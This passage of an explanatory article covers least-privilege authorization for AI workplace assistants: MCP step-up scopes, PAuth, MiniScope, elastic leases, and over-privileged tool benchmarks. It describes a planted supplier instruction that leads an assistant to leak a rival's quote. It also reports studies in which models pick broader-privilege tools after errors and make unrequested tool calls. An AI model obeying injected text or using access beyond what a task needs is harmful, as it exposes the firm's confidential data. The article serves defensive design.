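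| Wednesday: find the price in an attached quote | `files:read` | `tasks:read`, `tasks:write`, `files:read` |

On Thursday the employee asks for the task list again. The request needs one scope, but the token now has three. If someone at the supplier has planted an instruction in a task, the assistant could follow it, read a rival's quote and write the price where the supplier can see it. On Monday the same instruction would have failed because the token allowed neither step.

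The token grows because a client that steps up has to ask for its old scopes together with the new ones. If *Sₙ* is the set of scopes it requests after challenge *n*, and *Cₙ* is the set named in that challenge, then:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ

A union can stay the same size or grow, but it can't shrink.

The rule fixes a fault that Soormally reports in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* after testing a server with the Model Context Protocol's own client software. The client had permission to read employee records and then needed permission to change one. It requested the new scope and dropped the old one, so the next read failed. It then requested the reading scope and dropped the writing scope. This repeated in an endless loop, with the browser opening for approval each time. The protocol's November 2025 revision had told clients to treat a challenge's scopes as "authoritative", but Soormally found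 no instruction on whether to add these to the old scopes or replace them. The July revision settled this, and Tabata lists keeping earlier scopes among its clarifications.

The same rules contain no matching step for giving scopes back. Hardt's OAuth standard lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it renews a token, and the protocol's guidance tells servers to accept such reduced tokens. The assistant could therefore answer Thursday's question with an access token that only allows reading tasks, which would limit the damage if someone stole it. But the underlying grant would still cover all three scopes, so a thief with the refresh token could use it to get an access token for all of them.

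### Authorizing the task instead of the tool

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that narrower scopes can't solve the problem, because a scope specifies a kind of action but not its details. A bank can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but it never learns that the user wanted to send $100 to Bob. Some details don't exist yet when the user gives permission, as in "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account".

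Their design, PAuth, treats the user's request itself as the permission:

1. The user submits a task in ordinary language. Each server involved receives it through an interface that the agent can't alter.
2. Each server uses its own language model to translate the task into the call it should expect. Chase would expect one payment to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi returns the balance in a signed "envelope", which records the value and where it came from.
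4. Chase checks the agent's call against its own expectation. If the balance is $400, a $100 payment to Citi goes ahead. A payment of $101, or one to anybody else, needs the user's explicit approval.

The permission ends with the task, so permissions don't accumulate. Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls that changed values, swapped tools or skipped a condition. The tasks covered banking, travel, shopping, Slack and general office work. PAuth accepted every ordinary task and blocked every adversarial call.

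A user could get similar protection by checking every call by hand, but this would take many prompts. Of the 100 tasks, 26 needed at least five calls and another 18 needed three or four. If each of the rest needed at least one, the user would see at least:

(26 × 5) + (18 × 3) + (56 × 1) = 240 prompts

The perfect score depends on demanding assumptions. Every server must run a language model that translates tasks correctly, and the user must review each task before submitting it. A wrong translation will usually cause an unnecessary prompt instead of a security breach, because PAuth refuses anything unexpected. Sharma and colleagues also assume the task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

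That last assumption rules out much of what people ask a workspace assistant. For example, "What delivery date did we settle on for the new pump housings?" doesn't specify which channels to search, so Slack's model would have to decide whether the deal channel was part of the task. Including the channel would let the assistant read the director's remark about the bid, just as it can with scopes, while excluding it might make the assistant miss the answer or have to ask. PAuth is much better suited to making a payment or sharing a named file than to an open-ended search.

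PAuth also reduces privacy. Each server needs the user's task to work out what to expect, so Slack might receive details of a payment or a customer record that concerns another service. Under MCP's current design, Slack wouldn't see that part of the conversation.

### Whether a smallest permission exists

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the scopes that platforms already offer. It is designed to avoid both handwritten policies, which require security expertise, and enforcement by a language model, which can't give firm guarantees. As Xu (2026) describes it in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MiniScope maps which scopes include others across ten applications, then uses an optimization program to find the set that minimizes its objective function while still covering the agent's plan. The user is then asked to approve that set.

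This approach requires deciding which of two sufficient sets of permissions is smaller. Xu tested whether this can be done, using tables in which Google and Microsoft list the operations each permission allows. The tables cover 23,852 Google operations and 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph.

Let *T* be the operations a task needs and *A(F)* all the operations that a set of permissions *F* allows. The set is sufficient if it covers the task:

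T ⊆ A(F)

Xu counts *F* as smaller than another set *G* only if *G* allows everything *F* allows and more. So if two sufficient sets each allow something the other doesn't, neither is smaller.

One example is the task of reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two permissions would do, and nothing smaller would:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Can it change data? |
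|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

A firm that mainly fears damage would choose the read-only permission, but one more worried about disclosure might prefer the permission that reaches fewer services.

No single smallest set of permissions existed for 3.2% of the Google tasks and 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes. Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help an administrator choose. For the two main types of permission, the ratings were tied in 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs in which neither set was smaller. In one tied pair, one permission reached 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other reached 11.

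Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often an employee's request would run into the problem. But they show that software can't always find the least privilege until someone decides which harm matters most. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. That makes sense for an administrator who reviews eight services, but an employee who already skims consent screens would probably not read them.

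Xu's results are more encouraging about step-up authorization. In 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 simulated Google workflows, requesting permissions one step at a time led to the same minimum set of permissions as planning the whole workflow in advance. An assistant therefore loses little by not knowing its next step. It ends up with excess permissions mostly because it keeps them after the work is done.

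### Letting permissions expire and return

Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, would make an agent's extra authority temporary. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, on what more it can request. Each extra permission is a lease that ends automatically, and holding one uses up a budget that refills over time. The model can view how much of the budget each permission uses and can give one up early. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

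More powerful permissions cost more. As an illustration, Parkinson and colleagues suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, which they call the ceiling. If φ is the share of that combination already present in the session, the multiplier is:

1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Suppose the manufacturer forbids the assistant from combining outsiders' text, confidential data and a way to send data out. After the assistant reads the supplier channel, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. After it also reads the deal channel, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. If it then asks for permission to post to the supplier, the system always refuses.

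The refusal would still apply after the lease on the deal channel ended, because the director's remark would still be in the conversation. Only a new session would clear it. The refusal would stop the leak to the supplier that Slack's scopes can't block, but it would also inconvenience the employee. If the employee asked about the pump housings and the search happened to include the deal channel, they would have to open a new conversation to reply to the supplier.

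Parkinson and colleagues present the idea as a research agenda and haven't tested how well it works. They don't know whether a model would use the costs sensibly, since it has no reason of its own to save its budget. An administrator would also have to set the weights, which takes the same kind of judgment as Xu's choice between breadth and the power to change data.

Conditions can also change while an approved action is waiting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that numbers each version of an agent's authority. If new evidence reduces the authority, the number changes, and the system rejects an action approved under the old one. Shajari tested this only in a simulated trading system. In a workspace, it could stop a message that an employee approved shortly before an administrator withdrew the assistant's permission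 to post.

### What models do when they have a choice

An assistant with several permitted tools can choose one with more power than the task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated tasks. Any of six tools could complete each task, three of them ordinary and three with broader powers. For example, a model might answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace. The researchers also made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors.

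Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In tasks where the broader tools exposed too much data, which is the main worry with company messages, the rate was 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 38.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the exact figures are less useful than the large differences between models.

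Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool first in only five tasks, but it chose one after trying one ordinary tool in another 13 and after trying two in another 35. An outage at a workspace platform could therefore lead an assistant to use broader access when nobody is watching for it.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, also reports high rates of excess privilege at an earlier stage, when a model chooses a skill (a package of instructions and tools). Its tests cover email, online shopping and files.

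In Xu's experiment, six leading models picked a minimal set of permissions in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the models were choosing from a list of permissions, not trying to finish a task after an error. The 99.0% also overstates how good the choices were, because in 22.1% of the decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: operations allowed, ability to write, services reached and administrative power.

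A model can prefer the less powerful tool only if it can tell which one that is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. They then ran the same 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026.

The labels reduced premature use of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response time, in the same format, didn't help, so the privilege information seems to have made the difference. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of broader tools until the model had tried all the ordinary ones. Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. On the model that improved most, the two together raised the share of tasks completed without a broader tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

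A platform could easily add labels to tools, but someone the firm trusts has to write them, because a dishonest operator who can put hidden instructions in a tool's description can also label a dangerous tool as harmless.

A model can also do more than the user asked by using the right tool and then unnecessary ones. For example, a model asked for a bank balance might also fetch the transaction history. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including email and personnel systems. All seven made unnecessary tool calls, with an average of about 0.7 per request.

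Zhang and colleagues explain this as a difference in costs. If failing to make a needed call costs *m* and making an unneeded one costs *u*, a model that minimizes its expected cost makes a call whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds:

u ÷ (u + m)

If missing a needed call is four times as bad as making an unneeded one, the model fetches anything with more than a 20% chance of being relevant. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, not a proven mechanism, but it fits their finding that the wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no excess calls, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times as many calls as necessary.

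Their standard is strict because it counts only what the user's words literally require. Some users may want the extra information, but human reviewers judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral. An exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced the excess without making the models miss more of the calls they needed, but someone has to know the right list beforehand. For cases without such a list, the researchers had the model justify each planned call from the request and drop the calls it couldn't justify, which reduced the excess exposure of private data by 43%. The purchasing employee may get some of the same benefit more easily by asking about "the delivery date that the supplier offered in our shared channel."

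### What a firm can do now

PAuth and elastic least privilege need new software on the platform's side, the assistant's side or both. The manufacturer can narrow access today with five simpler measures, if its platforms and assistant support them:

| Measure | What it refuses | Extra prompts | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only connection | All posting, editing and deleting | None | The assistant can draft a reply but not send it |
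| Separate connections for reading and sending | Tasks that need both in one conversation | One more sign-in | The employee has to carry text from one to the other |
| Selected sites or channels | Questions whose answers are elsewhere | A request each time someone needs another site | The assistant can't find things in unexpected places |
| Expiry | Requests after the deadline | One at each renewal | Unattended work stops when access ends |
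| Confirmation before consequential actions | Whatever the employee rejects | One for each such action | Some speed, and unattended work has to wait |

Read-only access is probably the best starting point, because it adds no prompts and takes very little time. The assistant can still read too much, and another connected service may be able to send the data out.

**Separate tokens** limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. They don't stop an injected instruction if the assistant can use both tokens in the same conversation, so the firm has to separate the conversations too. On Slack, separate tokens would probably require two registered apps, because Slack adds newly approved scopes to those an app's token already has.

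**Selected sites** work well for an assistant with a narrow job. Microsoft offers them, while Slack's search scopes can't select individual channels. Suppose the manufacturer connected only its purchasing site, and that site could answer nine questions in ten. If all 400 employees asked five questions a day, the assistant would fail to answer 200 of them:

400 × 5 × 0.1 = 200

If even a few of those failures led to requests for more access, the administrator would soon be under pressure to open everything. The firm could avoid this by giving the narrow connection only to the purchasing team.

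**Expiry** removes forgotten connections, but it doesn't help against an attack that succeeds on the first day. Short intervals also require many more approvals. If access to one service expired daily, 400 employees working 250 days a year would have to approve it 100,000 times a year, compared with 1,600 times if it expired quarterly. Enterprise-Managed Authorization would avoid most of these approvals.

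Asking the employee to confirm an action works best for the few actions they can judge, such as sending a message to the supplier. Asking about every search would bring back consent fatigue.

A confirmation also doesn't prove who gave it. WorkOS points out that MCP's step-up process checks whether a token has enough permission, but not how recently a person signed in. Someone who had taken over the purchasing employee's session could therefore approve a broader token. A separate OAuth standard, RFC 9470, lets a service require a fresh sign-in, but MCP's authorization rules don't include it. The firm would be better off choosing a platform that requires a fresh sign-in for a payment or a bulk export.

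The manufacturer could also rearrange its channels to suit Slack's scopes. While the supplier channel is private, the scope that lets the assistant search it also gives it access to the deal channel. If the firm made the supplier channel public within its workspace, a read-only assistant with only the public scopes could answer the question without access to the deal channel. All 400 employees could then read what the supplier writes.
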